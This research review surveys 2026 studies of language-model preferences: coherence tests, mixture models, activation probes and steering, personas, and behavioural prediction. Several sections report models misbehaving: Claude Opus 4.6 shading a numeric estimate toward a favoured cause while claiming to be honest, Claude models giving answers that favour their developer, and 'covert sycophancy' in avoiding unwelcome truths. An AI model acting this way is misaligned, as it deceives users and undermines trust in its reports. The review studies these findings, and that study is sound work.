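If someone prefers A to B, she should also prefer an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used this principle to test the claim that coherence rises with scale. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. Each outcome and its variants formed a seven-step ladder. One ladder, for example, ran from a poor-quality generator to an excellent one. GPT-5.5 then checked the order of the steps, and 100 of 146 ladders passed.

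The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with reasoning on and the same model with reasoning off as two. Each configuration compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, with each option listed first in half of the comparisons. This produced 3,000 curves, each showing how often each of a ladder's seven steps beat one of the statements. A curve met the main criterion, strict monotonicity, if the win rate never fell from one step to the next.

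On average, only 59.5% of curves passed. The best configuration, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1%. But when models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. A model could therefore prefer an improved A to A, A to B, and B to the improved A, which is a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues concluded that earlier research had overstated how coherent models are.

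Strict monotonicity is a harsh test. Suppose the seven steps of a ladder win 2, 4, 7, 10, 9, 15 and 18 times out of 20. The curve fails because the fifth step has one win fewer than the fourth. Each curve has six chances to dip, so if each chance were only 8%, about 39% of curves would fail, which is close to the average failure rate in the experiment. But a random order of seven different win rates would pass only once in 5,040 times.

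The researchers anticipated this objection and added less strict tests. They fitted the closest never-falling curve to each observed curve, and the fits were good (an average R² of 0.932). They also used the Jonckheere–Terpstra test to look for an overall upward trend in the individual answers, and found a significant one in 77.2% of curves. Finally, they tested whether knowing the step helped to predict held-out answers. Their predictions ranked a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the steps.

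These results show that the models' answers depended on the steps. But the dips may not be real contradictions, because someone with a perfect ranking and noisy answers would also produce a strong upward trend with occasional dips.

Ajayi and colleagues argue against the noise explanation because the models were decisive on individual pairs and failures were concentrated in certain topics. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about life and species passed, but only 39% of those about personal freedom did. However, noise doesn't have to be spread evenly, since people also answer less consistently when options are close. The topic figures also come from only four ladders about life and species and three about freedom. Counting the curves that fall from nearly 20 wins to nearly none would be more informative, since noise would rarely cause such a drop.

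The test can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. If a model always answered "A", each option would win exactly 10 times out of 20 at every step, and the model would pass all 3,000 curves while getting only half of the direct comparisons right. A coherent model can also have flat curves, since it should prefer the end of a war to even an excellent generator. Claude Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves, and its two configurations had the fewest significant upward trends. Its high score may partly come from comparisons in which improving the outcome made no difference.

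### Size, distillation and post-training

The GPT-5.4 family comes in three versions, presumably in increasing order of size:

| Model | Curves passed, reasoning off | Curves passed, reasoning on | Better step chosen directly, off | Better step chosen directly, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 99.4% |

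GPT-5.4 mini passed the strict monotonicity test on more curves than the full GPT-5.4, with or without reasoning. But in both modes, larger models chose the better step in a greater share of direct comparisons, so whether coherence rises with size across these three models depends on the measure. Comparisons between companies don't show a clear effect of size on strict monotonicity either. Ministral 3B passed on 58.2% of curves and Llama 3.1 8B on 60.0%, about the same as GPT-5.4 with reasoning.

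Small models often learn from the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation may make a model's values more coherent, which would explain Mini's score. This could happen if a small model learned the larger model's usual answers without the occasional deviations. But Nano, which may also be distilled, did much worse than GPT-5.4 without reasoning. To test the idea properly, researchers would need two small models that differ only in whether they were trained by distillation.

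The largest gap in the experiment was between a base model and its post-trained version. GLM-4.5 passed 10.1% of curves before post-training and 79.5% afterwards, with reasoning off. If the two scores are comparable, post-training matters far more than size.

However, the researchers scored the base model from the probabilities it assigned to each answer instead of sampling answers. If they used those probabilities directly as win rates, a fall from 50.2% to 50.1% would have failed a curve. A post-trained model that gave the same answer 20 times at both steps would have tied and passed. The more forgiving tests support this explanation:

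| | GLM-4.5 base | GLM-4.5 post-trained, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Curves that never fall | 10.1% | 79.5% |
| Fit of the closest never-falling curve (R²) | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| Curves with a significant upward trend | 87.4% | 79.1% |

The base model apparently already favoured improved outcomes, and post-training may mostly have made its answers more decisive. This would fit Ge and colleagues' finding that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 was already highly decisive about gambles after the first stage of post-training. But one pair of models is not enough to establish this, and Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare.

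### Does reasoning help?

Reasoning raised the share of curves passed by 17 to 33 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family, and Nano with reasoning passed a larger share than GPT-5.4 without it. Outside that family, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 4 points and Nemotron 3 Super gained 2, while the post-trained GLM-4.5 lost 9. When reasoning was on, the prompt also included an instruction to take time before answering.

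Flat curves may account for some of the gains. With reasoning on, fewer curves had a significant upward trend in all three GPT-5.4 models. For Nano, the share fell from 86.1% to 76.8%. If reasoning makes a model choose the same side at all seven steps, the curve is flat and will pass without showing that the model detected the improvements.

Ajayi and colleagues think reasoning brings out evaluations a model already has rather than creating new ones, because it helped most on topics where models were already fairly consistent. With reasoning, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 56% to 90% on curves about life and species, but only from 7% to 10% on curves about religion. Religion had only one ladder, so that increase is one extra curve out of 30.

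A model may also answer consistently after reasoning about a case once, but reach a different view when it reasons about the case again. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

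### Different definitions of coherence

Part of the disagreement about scale comes from what each test counts as incoherent. Two hypothetical choosers would get very different results:

| Measure | Has one ranking but answers noisily | Always answers "A" |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle rate, with options in random order | Can be nearly 25% | About 25% |
| Strict monotonicity | Fails many curves | Passes every curve |
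| Test for an upward trend | Often passes | Never passes |

Mazeika and colleagues also count decisiveness towards coherence, as does *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which reports it alongside a Thurstone fit. A chooser who is indifferent between many outcomes will then look less coherent, even if she never contradicts herself.

Another definition of coherence requires models to make trade-offs. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, reports that Mikaelson and colleagues told models to collect points and attached an increasing penalty to one of the options. They found coherent preferences in only 10.4% of combinations of model and penalty type, and no preferences in 54.2%. A model that kept collecting points whatever the penalty would have no switching point to measure, but it could still have a perfectly consistent ranking with points at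 the top.

These experiments also used different models and outcomes, so Hung kept both fixed and changed only the type of question. The 15 outcomes all concerned AI welfare, such as shutdown or loss of memory, and the five question types included forced choices, rising costs and exchange rates. Three of the eight models gave too few usable answers for the main analysis. For the other five, 87.6% of the variation between the models' rankings depended on question type, and 12.4% was common to all five types. In simulations where question type made no difference, the share that depended on question type exceeded 36.5% only one time in 20. Hung estimates that researchers would need about 38 question types to measure a model's ranking with a reliability of 0.80.

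## Does a language model have one set of preferences or several?

We can fit a utility function to any choices if we have enough freedom in how we describe the options. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea. We could treat "tea when the alternative is coffee" and "tea when the alternative is juice" as different options, and do the same for the other drinks. She has then made one choice from each of three unrelated pairs, so there is no cycle. But this utility function doesn't predict any of her other choices.

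A good fit is therefore evidence of preferences only if the analyst fixes the options in advance and the choices could have failed to fit. The fit should also predict choices that the analyst did not use to produce it, and hold when the context changes in ways that shouldn't matter. Mazeika and colleagues tested their utilities on new pairs for all their models, but checked different wordings and contexts for only two models. Buchanan and Foster likewise treat their conditions for stable preferences as restrictions to test, not as automatic results of how language models work.

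Even a fit that passes these tests only describes behaviour, as *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) acknowledges about its own method. The answers could still come from one ranking or several.

### Testing for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight models four tasks, each with 50 items. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities and the isotope with the longer half-life. They also chose which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from an online experiment called the Moral Machine. Every pair appeared in both orders and with four prompts, two of which gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

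The researchers ranked the items by how often each one won, then measured how far the choice rates in every set of three fell short of strong stochastic transitivity (by 0.2, for example, if a rate that should be at least 0.8 was only 0.6). To estimate how many shortfalls random variation alone would produce, they fitted a curve relating the probability of choosing one item over another to the gap between their average win rates, then simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it.

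The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. This also held within each prompt and order, but the size of the difference varied widely. The typical excess was 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine and 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities. An excess as small as Qwen's has little practical meaning and could even come from the method, because the fitted curve approximates a random utility model well only when the items' scores are fairly close together.

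### How a mixture works

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model has several preference orderings and uses one of them for each answer. They call this a "parliament of thoughts" and trace it to training on text by millions of authors and feedback from many people. They stress that models only behave as if they had several orderings.

In one of their examples, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Three orderings could produce this cycle (the shares are invented):

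| Whom to sacrifice, from first to last | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Athlete, executive, old woman | 40% |
| Executive, old woman, athlete | 30% |
| Old woman, athlete, executive | 30% |

The athlete comes before the executive in 70% of answers, the executive before the old woman in 70%, and the old woman before the athlete in 60%. These majorities form a cycle even though none of the individual orderings contains one. Condorcet described this paradox for elections in 1785, and Regenwetter and colleagues used the same idea to explain cycles in people's preferences.

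The full model adds noise to each ordering:

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ × [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) × exp(θᵢₖ) / ( exp(θᵢₖ) + exp(θⱼₖ) ) ]

Here πₖ is the share of answers that use ordering k, and θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ordering. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry formula. αₖ is the probability that the model chooses by coin flip. The researchers included it because models sometimes refuse to choose in hard cases or say they are picking at random. If αₖ is 0.2 and one item scores 2 points higher than the other, the model chooses it 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.88 ≈ 80% of the time.

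To count the orderings, the researchers calculated an effective number that gives less weight to rarely used ones:

effective number = exp( −Σₖ πₖ ln πₖ )

Three equally common orderings count as 3, but shares of 90% and 10% count as only 1.4. The fit allowed at most five orderings, and the results ranged from 1 to almost 5:

| Model | Moral Machine | Jokes | Half-lives | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
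| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 4.08 | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 1.99 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 1.00 | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 4.48 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 2.97* | 1.11 |

Asterisks mark fits that did not converge well. The values near 5 are also uncertain, because they are close to the maximum and the method was less accurate on simulated data with five orderings.

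### Does the mixture explain the choices?

A mixture of five orderings of 50 items uses about 250 numbers to fit the choice rates for 1,225 pairs, so it can easily fit better than a single ordering even if it isn't true. Chawla and colleagues therefore hid all the answers for a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry ordering, with or without coin flips. It improved predictions most for the Moral Machine and half-lives.

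For jokes and cities, predictions improved little or not at all, even though nine of the 14 fits had an effective number above 1.6. A high effective number is therefore not strong evidence of several orderings unless predictions also improve.

The mixture also doesn't explain all of the violations. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number of orderings was 1.00, yet all eight failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity. OLMo 3 7B had one of the largest excesses on half-lives (0.077) and still needed only one ordering. Something other than a mixture must have caused these violations, and it may have contributed to the rest.

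### Are the orderings values?

On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B had one ordering, which spared children and pregnant women and sacrificed executives and criminals. People's answers had an effective number of 2.57 orderings. The most common, with a 59% share, was similar to Gemma 4's (rank correlation 0.68). Another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. These orderings look like recognizable moral views, but the human data pool many people's answers, so they don't show that any individual switches between views.

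The models' orderings are not always so easy to interpret. One of Gemma 3 12B's spared pregnant women but sacrificed babies in strollers.

Questions of fact also produced several orderings. Denver is the 19th largest US city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked it 41st in its most common ordering and third in two others, which had a combined share of 41%. Different values wouldn't explain this disagreement about a city's size. Chawla and colleagues call it "structured confusion", meaning persistent errors about particular items, and apply the idea of plural values only to moral and aesthetic questions.

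That distinction comes from the subject of the questions, because the mixture model treats both kinds of answer the same way. A language model could be as confused about what people think of executives as it is about Denver. To call an ordering a value, we would need evidence that the fit can't provide, such as consistent reasons for the choices or an effect on what the language model does in other situations.

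### Reading preferences from activations

Researchers can also look for preferences inside a model. A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token of text it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Here, researchers choose the weights so that the total predicts the utility of an option.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the average and variance of each outcome's utility. The probes were more accurate in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the answers. The researchers took this as direct evidence that the models represent utility. But a probe could also succeed by detecting an outcome's topic. If a model ranks everything about war low, a probe that detects war will predict many of its utilities.

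In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which of two tasks to complete, from a pool of 6,000 that included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests. These choices are revealed preferences, whereas Mazeika and colleagues measured stated ones. Probes trained on each model's own representations predicted its utilities for new tasks, with correlations of 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. For topics that the researchers had left out of the training data, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. Probes trained on a separate model's representations of the text were less accurate, so the content of the tasks probably doesn't explain all of the accuracy.

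The researchers then changed Gemma's activations, a technique called steering. The probe's weights define a direction in which predicted utility rises. When the researchers pushed the first task's activations in this direction and the second task's in the opposite direction, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing both pushes lowered it to about 1%, and pushing in a random direction had no effect. Mazeika and colleagues used their probes only to predict utilities, so they could not show that the activations influenced choices.

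However, the steering results do not show that Gemma normally relies on this direction. When the researchers removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Either the model has other ways to make the choice, or removing one direction is too small a change to matter. In a pilot test on Qwen, steering had almost no effect, even though the probe predicted Qwen's utilities better than Gemma's.

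### Changing the persona

Gilg and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma with six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. The personas had very different preferences. The evil persona's utilities even correlated slightly negatively with the default assistant's (−0.15).

The probe seems to have learned more than what the assistant likes, because it predicted the evil persona's choices better than the assistant's own utilities did. Its predictions had a weak positive correlation (0.24) with the evil persona's utilities. The probe also predicted every other persona's choices better than the assistant's utilities did.

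The researchers also wrote replies that carried out harmful requests and matching harmless ones, and compared the probe's scores for the two:

| Harmful score minus harmless score | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on a separate model's text representation | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's activations seem to encode something like "good from the current persona's point of view". The steering results fit this interpretation. Steering along the direction learned from the assistant controlled the choices of all six personas. In open-ended answers, it made the evil persona more evil but did not make the assistant evil at all.

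Sharing between personas has limits. In Qwen, the gap between harmful and harmless replies shrank under the evil persona but did not reverse. When the researchers created a sadistic persona by fine-tuning Qwen instead of prompting it, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities. But probes transferred to characters that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.1 8B, so fine-tuning doesn't always prevent sharing.

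### One agent, several perspectives or a persona?

One reading is that a language model is a single agent that answers noisily. The best evidence for this is that its ranking changes little when the context changes in unimportant ways. GPT-4o's utilities were highly correlated across seven languages, and Gemma's utilities with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant" had a correlation of 0.975 with its utilities without it.

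Chawla and colleagues' results are weaker evidence against a single noisy agent than they seem. Their single-ordering models give every item the same amount of noise. A Thurstone model with unequal noise can also fail their test, and it might have predicted the hidden answers as well as the mixture did. The Thurstone model can't produce majority cycles like the one with the athlete, but that example is one of 19,600 possible sets of three. Better evidence would be a count showing more majority cycles than sampling error would produce. The dips in Ajayi and colleagues' ladder experiment might also be noise.

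The personas are a more serious problem for this reading. A single agent could still be playing many parts, as an actor can play a murderer without wanting to kill anyone. If so, we would expect to find the agent's own preferences underneath each role. Gilg and colleagues looked for traces of the assistant's preferences in their probes' predictions for other personas, and found them no more prominent than those of several other characters. This doesn't rule out an underlying agent whose preferences differ from the assistant's.

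The mixture reading can explain why answers to the same prompt follow different patterns, and the best evidence for it is that it improves predictions of hidden answers about moral dilemmas. However, the researchers fitted the mixture to answers pooled across all four prompts, so some orderings may come from the roles that two of the prompts assigned. They also acknowledge that noise shared between similar items could look like a mixture. For example, a model's leniency towards all executives could vary from answer to answer without the model having a separate ordering for each level of leniency.

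On the persona reading, preferences belong to the character a model is currently presenting, and a prompt can change that character. The strongest evidence is that the evil persona prompt changed both the model's choices and the probe's scores. The model may just be following an instruction to act evil, but steering along the probe's direction could make the evil persona choose harmless tasks against its instructions, so the direction does not simply represent obedience to the prompt. The probe's near-zero transfer to the fine-tuned sadist is consistent with separate personas, but it is evidence against all of them sharing one internal scale.

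A persona that changes only with the prompt can't explain why answers to the same prompt vary. If the persona also varies from one answer to the next, this reading becomes a version of the mixture, in which the model picks a preference ordering for each reply. We can't test for a mixture directly with Chawla and colleagues' data, because the models made each choice separately. An experimenter could instead ask for several choices in one reply. If there is a mixture, a reply that spares the old woman should also tend to spare other vulnerable people. Independent noise would not produce this pattern, but a model might also produce it by keeping later choices consistent with earlier ones.

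## Do measured preferences predict what a language model does?

A language model's preferences matter most in practice if they affect what the model does, whether they belong to one agent, several perspectives or a persona. Stated preferences alone can't show whether they have this effect, so several groups have measured preferences in one setting and looked for their effects in another.

### Working for a preferred outcome

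Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models do better work when that work would bring about an outcome they prefer. The researchers first fitted utilities to seven models, and these predicted 94% of new forced-choice answers. The same models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The researchers told the model that each task was a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won.

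For each comparison, a model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 might write one essay to save 1,000 Buddhists and another to save one Hindu. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing which outcome each was written for. They saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

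The researchers also ran comparisons that had nothing to do with a model's own ranking. The last column counts clear effects among the 28 combinations of model and task:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first, without ties | Clear effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Plea to try as hard as possible | No plea | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
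| Model is "world-class" at the task | Model is "skilled" at it | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | – |

Models wrote better when the researchers simply urged them to, but not when the work would bring about something they had ranked highly.

The count of 0 out of 28 is weak evidence against an effect, because each combination had only about 300 comparisons and more than half of all comparisons ended in a tie. With the correction for running 28 tests, the preferred side had to win roughly 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties to count as a clear effect. The overall average is better evidence. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any general effect is probably much smaller than that of calling the model world-class.

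### Were the models already doing their best?

The same models wrote better entries when they received the plea for effort, which is evidence that they had room to improve and that an incentive could have helped. Zhou and Ackerman also compared entries written for high-ranked outcomes with entries written without the plea, and those for high-ranked outcomes won only 48.6% of the time. The prompt without the plea offered money for a children's hospital, which the models may also have valued. But entries for high-ranked outcomes did no better against entries from a prompt that offered no outcome, even when the high-ranked outcome was saving 1,000 lives.

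A weaker version of the reply could still be right. The plea made the failure reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. The plea may have changed how the models interpreted the request without getting them to use effort they had been holding back. If post-training teaches a model to write to the same standard unless a user asks for more, the model may have preferences that can't affect the quality of its writing, just as a doctor may like some patients more than others but treat them all with equal care.

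The low-ranked outcomes were also mostly good ones. In three of the four lists, the models chose between saving more or fewer lives, or between saving different groups. Someone who cares about lives might try equally hard for either outcome, and the researchers did not test how people would respond. The fourth list is a better test because it included policies that the models ranked very low, such as a nationwide ban on abortion. Even there, a larger gap in utility did not significantly increase the win rate. Across all four lists, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, but the win rate did not rise steadily across the other nine-tenths.

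The models may not have believed that a sponsor would save lives because of an essay. But they wrote worse entries when nearly the same prompt described a harmful outcome, even after the researchers had removed refusals. So they did not simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. However, post-training may have taught them to hold back when a request mentions something harmful, and they could do this without weighing how much they believed the offer or wanted the outcome.

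Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these rankings do not work as incentives for better writing in the seven models tested, which did not include the most capable ones available. It is weaker evidence about situations where a model's answer directly decides what happens.

### Advice, estimates and supposedly random choices

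*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined five leading models. According to Zhou and Ackerman, the study found that the models' donation advice and refusals followed their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

These results are compatible with the essay experiment. A user who asks where to donate is asking the model to evaluate options, much as the forced-choice question behind the ranking did. A model can give an answer that fits its ranking without wanting anything, but the ranking still affects where the money goes if the user follows the advice.

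Preferences can also affect answers that should not depend on them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad cause otherwise. A matching prompt swapped the two causes. The number of spots is the same in both cases, so a consistent difference between the estimates is evidence of bias.

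Most models showed some bias towards the good cause. In one example, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. In its reasoning, the model first estimated 54 million, then lowered the number of spots per giraffe several times and ended at 36 million. It repeatedly claimed during this reasoning to be giving an honest estimate.

Claude models also gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when a user was considering investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when the user mentioned OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias on this question, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against its developer, Google.

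In most of these tests, the researchers inferred a model's values from the same behaviour that the values were supposed to explain. Betley and colleagues came closer to testing a real prediction. They first asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In separate conversations, they asked the models to pick at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often picked the activity they had said they liked more. They remained biased even when they could have used a clock to randomize.

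Preferences may have affected the giraffe estimate but not the essay because the tasks differed. In the bet, a model could secure the better outcome by changing one number. In the competition, it had to write a better essay than unknown rivals, and extra effort might have achieved nothing. The two experiments also used different models. Betley and colleagues report that models tried harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which seems to conflict with the essay result. But the researchers call that experiment exploratory and note that many of the biases in their paper are small. The recipient was also part of the task, not a reward for doing it well.

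### Stated and implied costs

A model's decisions may imply different priorities from the ones it reports. Suppose a model has to decide whether to diagnose a disease, and a missed case is c times as bad as a false alarm. If the probability of disease is p, diagnosing has an expected cost of 1 − p and not diagnosing has an expected cost of pc. The model should therefore diagnose when

p > 1 / (1 + c)

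If a language model diagnoses a disease whenever its probability is above 20%, it acts as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. If it then rates a missed case as ten times as bad, that rating conflicts with its decisions, because a ratio of ten implies diagnosing at any probability above about 9%.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* makes this comparison in four areas of medical diagnosis. The researchers asked models for probabilities and decisions, with the option to defer, then found the costs that best explained the decisions. Because the decisions affected no patients, "implied costs" is a safer description of the results than the paper's term, "revealed preferences."

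Many models were coherent to some degree, but the same study found that they often misreported the cost ratios their decisions implied. The implied costs also changed when the researchers included a probability of disease in the prompt. The models then deferred less, so the estimated cost of deferring rose. Knowing the probability should affect a decision, but not how bad each mistake is. This may be because the probabilities the models had reported were not the ones they had been using to decide.

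The researchers also told models how to weigh their mistakes. They scored a model 0 if the weights implied by its decisions stayed the same and 1 if they reached the target. For example, if a model starts with an implied ratio of 4 and is told to use 10, decisions that imply a ratio of 7 would score 0.5. A negative score means that the model moved the wrong way, and a score above 1 means that it overshot. The models had significant difficulty adopting the weights they were given.

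People can also be wrong about how they choose, as some of Tversky's participants were. Implied costs have an advantage for predicting decisions because researchers estimate them from decisions. But if these costs change when the prompt includes a probability, a forecast based on one prompt format may fail in another. Similarly, in *Mind the Gap*, how well models' abstract values matched their choices in dilemmas depended on whether the models could decline to choose.

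### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, the model had to start on whichever task it chose. Wang and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind with 20 models.

In the first, a model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The three tedious kinds of task were sorting words alphabetically, converting temperatures and writing Roman numerals. The three creative kinds included inventing metaphors and humorous meanings for acronyms. Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, even when the researchers compared tasks requiring the same amount of text. The difference tended to be larger in more capable models.

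This looks like boredom, but a model that had learned to avoid errors would also prefer the shorter list of conversions. Each extra conversion is another chance to make a checkable mistake, which isn't true of an extra metaphor. The contrast between conversions and metaphors does rule out a simple preference for writing less.

In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers took 180 questions from the website Quora and added 20 "leisure" questions. To create these, they let models write about anything they liked and had a language model turn the resulting texts into questions that might have prompted them. One was about what makes fungi so special. Nearly every model liked the leisure questions best, followed by requests to explain a concept or solve a technical problem. All 20 models disliked giving recommendations and making ethical judgments.

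The leisure result shows that what models write when they are free to choose predicts which questions they prefer. However, the leisure questions were the only ones written by a language model. The researchers tried to make them sound like real Quora posts, but models may still have preferred something about their style.

Wang and colleagues also estimated how particular features affected the choices, using a larger set of questions. Converting their pooled scores into probabilities gives the chance that a model would choose a question with each feature over an otherwise similar one at the baseline level:

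| Feature | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| The answer could be very helpful | 76% |
| The answer could cause harm | 33% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | 14% |
| The question is obscene | 7% |

The researchers call the third result covert sycophancy, because the models avoided telling people things they wouldn't want to hear. The result depends on the models' own labels for each question's features, and the models disagreed moderately about those labels. It also doesn't show that a model would answer dishonestly if the only question available called for an unwelcome answer.

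The third experiment used GDPval, a set of work tasks that OpenAI researchers assembled from 44 occupations. Models preferred professional, scientific and technical work, and disliked tasks from real estate, retail and finance. But their preferences were less similar for work tasks than for questions. The median rank correlation between two models was 0.53 for the nine sectors, compared with 0.79 for the ten categories of question. For individual items, it was 0.46 for work tasks and 0.63 for questions.

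Some of this difference may be noise. Position bias was generally stronger with the work tasks, perhaps because their descriptions were longer. Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever task came first by odds of 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues included position bias in their fitted model, but choices that depend almost entirely on order contain little information about anything else.

Models may also differ more from one another when they act. When Wang and colleagues gave them free time and no tools, 84% of their essays had a contemplative tone. With a terminal and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to produce mathematical visualizations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

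These choices are more like ordinary decisions than answers about asteroid strikes are, because the model has to do the task it chooses. The requirement matters to a person because she will have to spend an hour alphabetizing. It is less clear what burden it places on a language model, which names its choice before starting the work. Researchers could test whether the requirement matters by asking for the same choices with and without it. The GDPval experiment also can't show whether models work harder on tasks they prefer, because the researchers stopped each answer after 300 tokens. The models had no information about this cutoff, so it shouldn't have affected their choices.

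### Several decisions in a row

In a longer interaction, a model may have to weigh its own gain against someone else's and consider what will happen next. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tested whether preferences measured one decision at a time predict choices in games of one to five rounds. The models were Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

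In each round, a model received 10 tokens and decided how many to use, while a scripted partner followed a rule that the researchers had disclosed. In one game, the players could contribute to a public good. In another, they had to contribute enough to avoid the risk of a shared loss, and in the third, they drew on a resource that could run out. Their choices could also help or harm the environment. The researchers described each player's preferences with a utility function, shown here without its scaling factor:

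U = m × [ (1 − a) × own money + a × partner's money ] − q × money gap + e × environmental outcome

The weights m, q and e describe how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment. The altruism parameter a describes how much the player cares about the partner's money, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who cares only about the partner's money.

Small differences in these parameters can have large effects. Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to each player. Contributing one costs the player 0.4 tokens and earns the partner 0.6, so if we ignore inequality and the environment, it changes utility in proportion to

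−0.4 × (1 − a) + 0.6 × a = a − 0.4

A player with a = 0.5 should contribute everything, while a player with a = 0 should contribute nothing.

Each model's preferences differed by about this much between the games and a set of single-decision tests. Abels and colleagues gave the three models 15 of these tests, such as dividing money or paying for environmental benefits. In the tests, all three models gave their partner's money about as much weight as their own, but in the games their estimated altruism was close to zero. They also gave the environment less weight in the games than in the tests.

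Selfish-looking choices can result from poor planning, such as when a model fails to foresee that a contribution will bring benefits later. The researchers therefore included parameters for looking only one round ahead, discounting later rounds, repeating earlier choices and choosing at random. They also compared predictions for the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than their answers to the tests had predicted.

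This is a clear failure of prediction, but it doesn't show which measurement is right. Tests about dividing money may resemble questionnaires about generosity, and the rules of a game may suggest that the aim is to win. The researchers used only one description of each game, so a different description could have produced different estimates.

Behaviour in one game was a better guide to behaviour in another. In this part of the experiment, the models played as 23 personas, such as one instructed to care only about its own money. Abels and colleagues fitted the parameters to behaviour in one game and used them, unchanged, to predict behaviour in another. These predictions were usually at least as accurate as assuming that the model would follow its persona's instructions perfectly.

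Some of this consistency must come from the instructions, which were the same in every game. But the estimates for inequality were usually closer to those from another game than to the instructions, so at least some departures from the instructions carried over between games. Other departures were specific to one game. For example, personas told to care only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1. Their average weight was 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.99 in the game with a shared loss, but only 0.42 in the resource game.

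### Long tasks and exploitable trades

None of these experiments is a good test of whether a model's preferences stay the same over a long task. The games lasted at most five rounds, and the free-time sessions at most ten turns. Mazeika and colleagues did show models long records of software work before asking their questions, but those models had not done the work themselves. A better experiment would measure an agent's preferences before, during and after several hours of its own activity, and compare them with those of an agent that had been idle. It would also need to separate changes in preferences from drift away from an assigned goal, because an agent can forget its instructions while still ranking outcomes as it did before.

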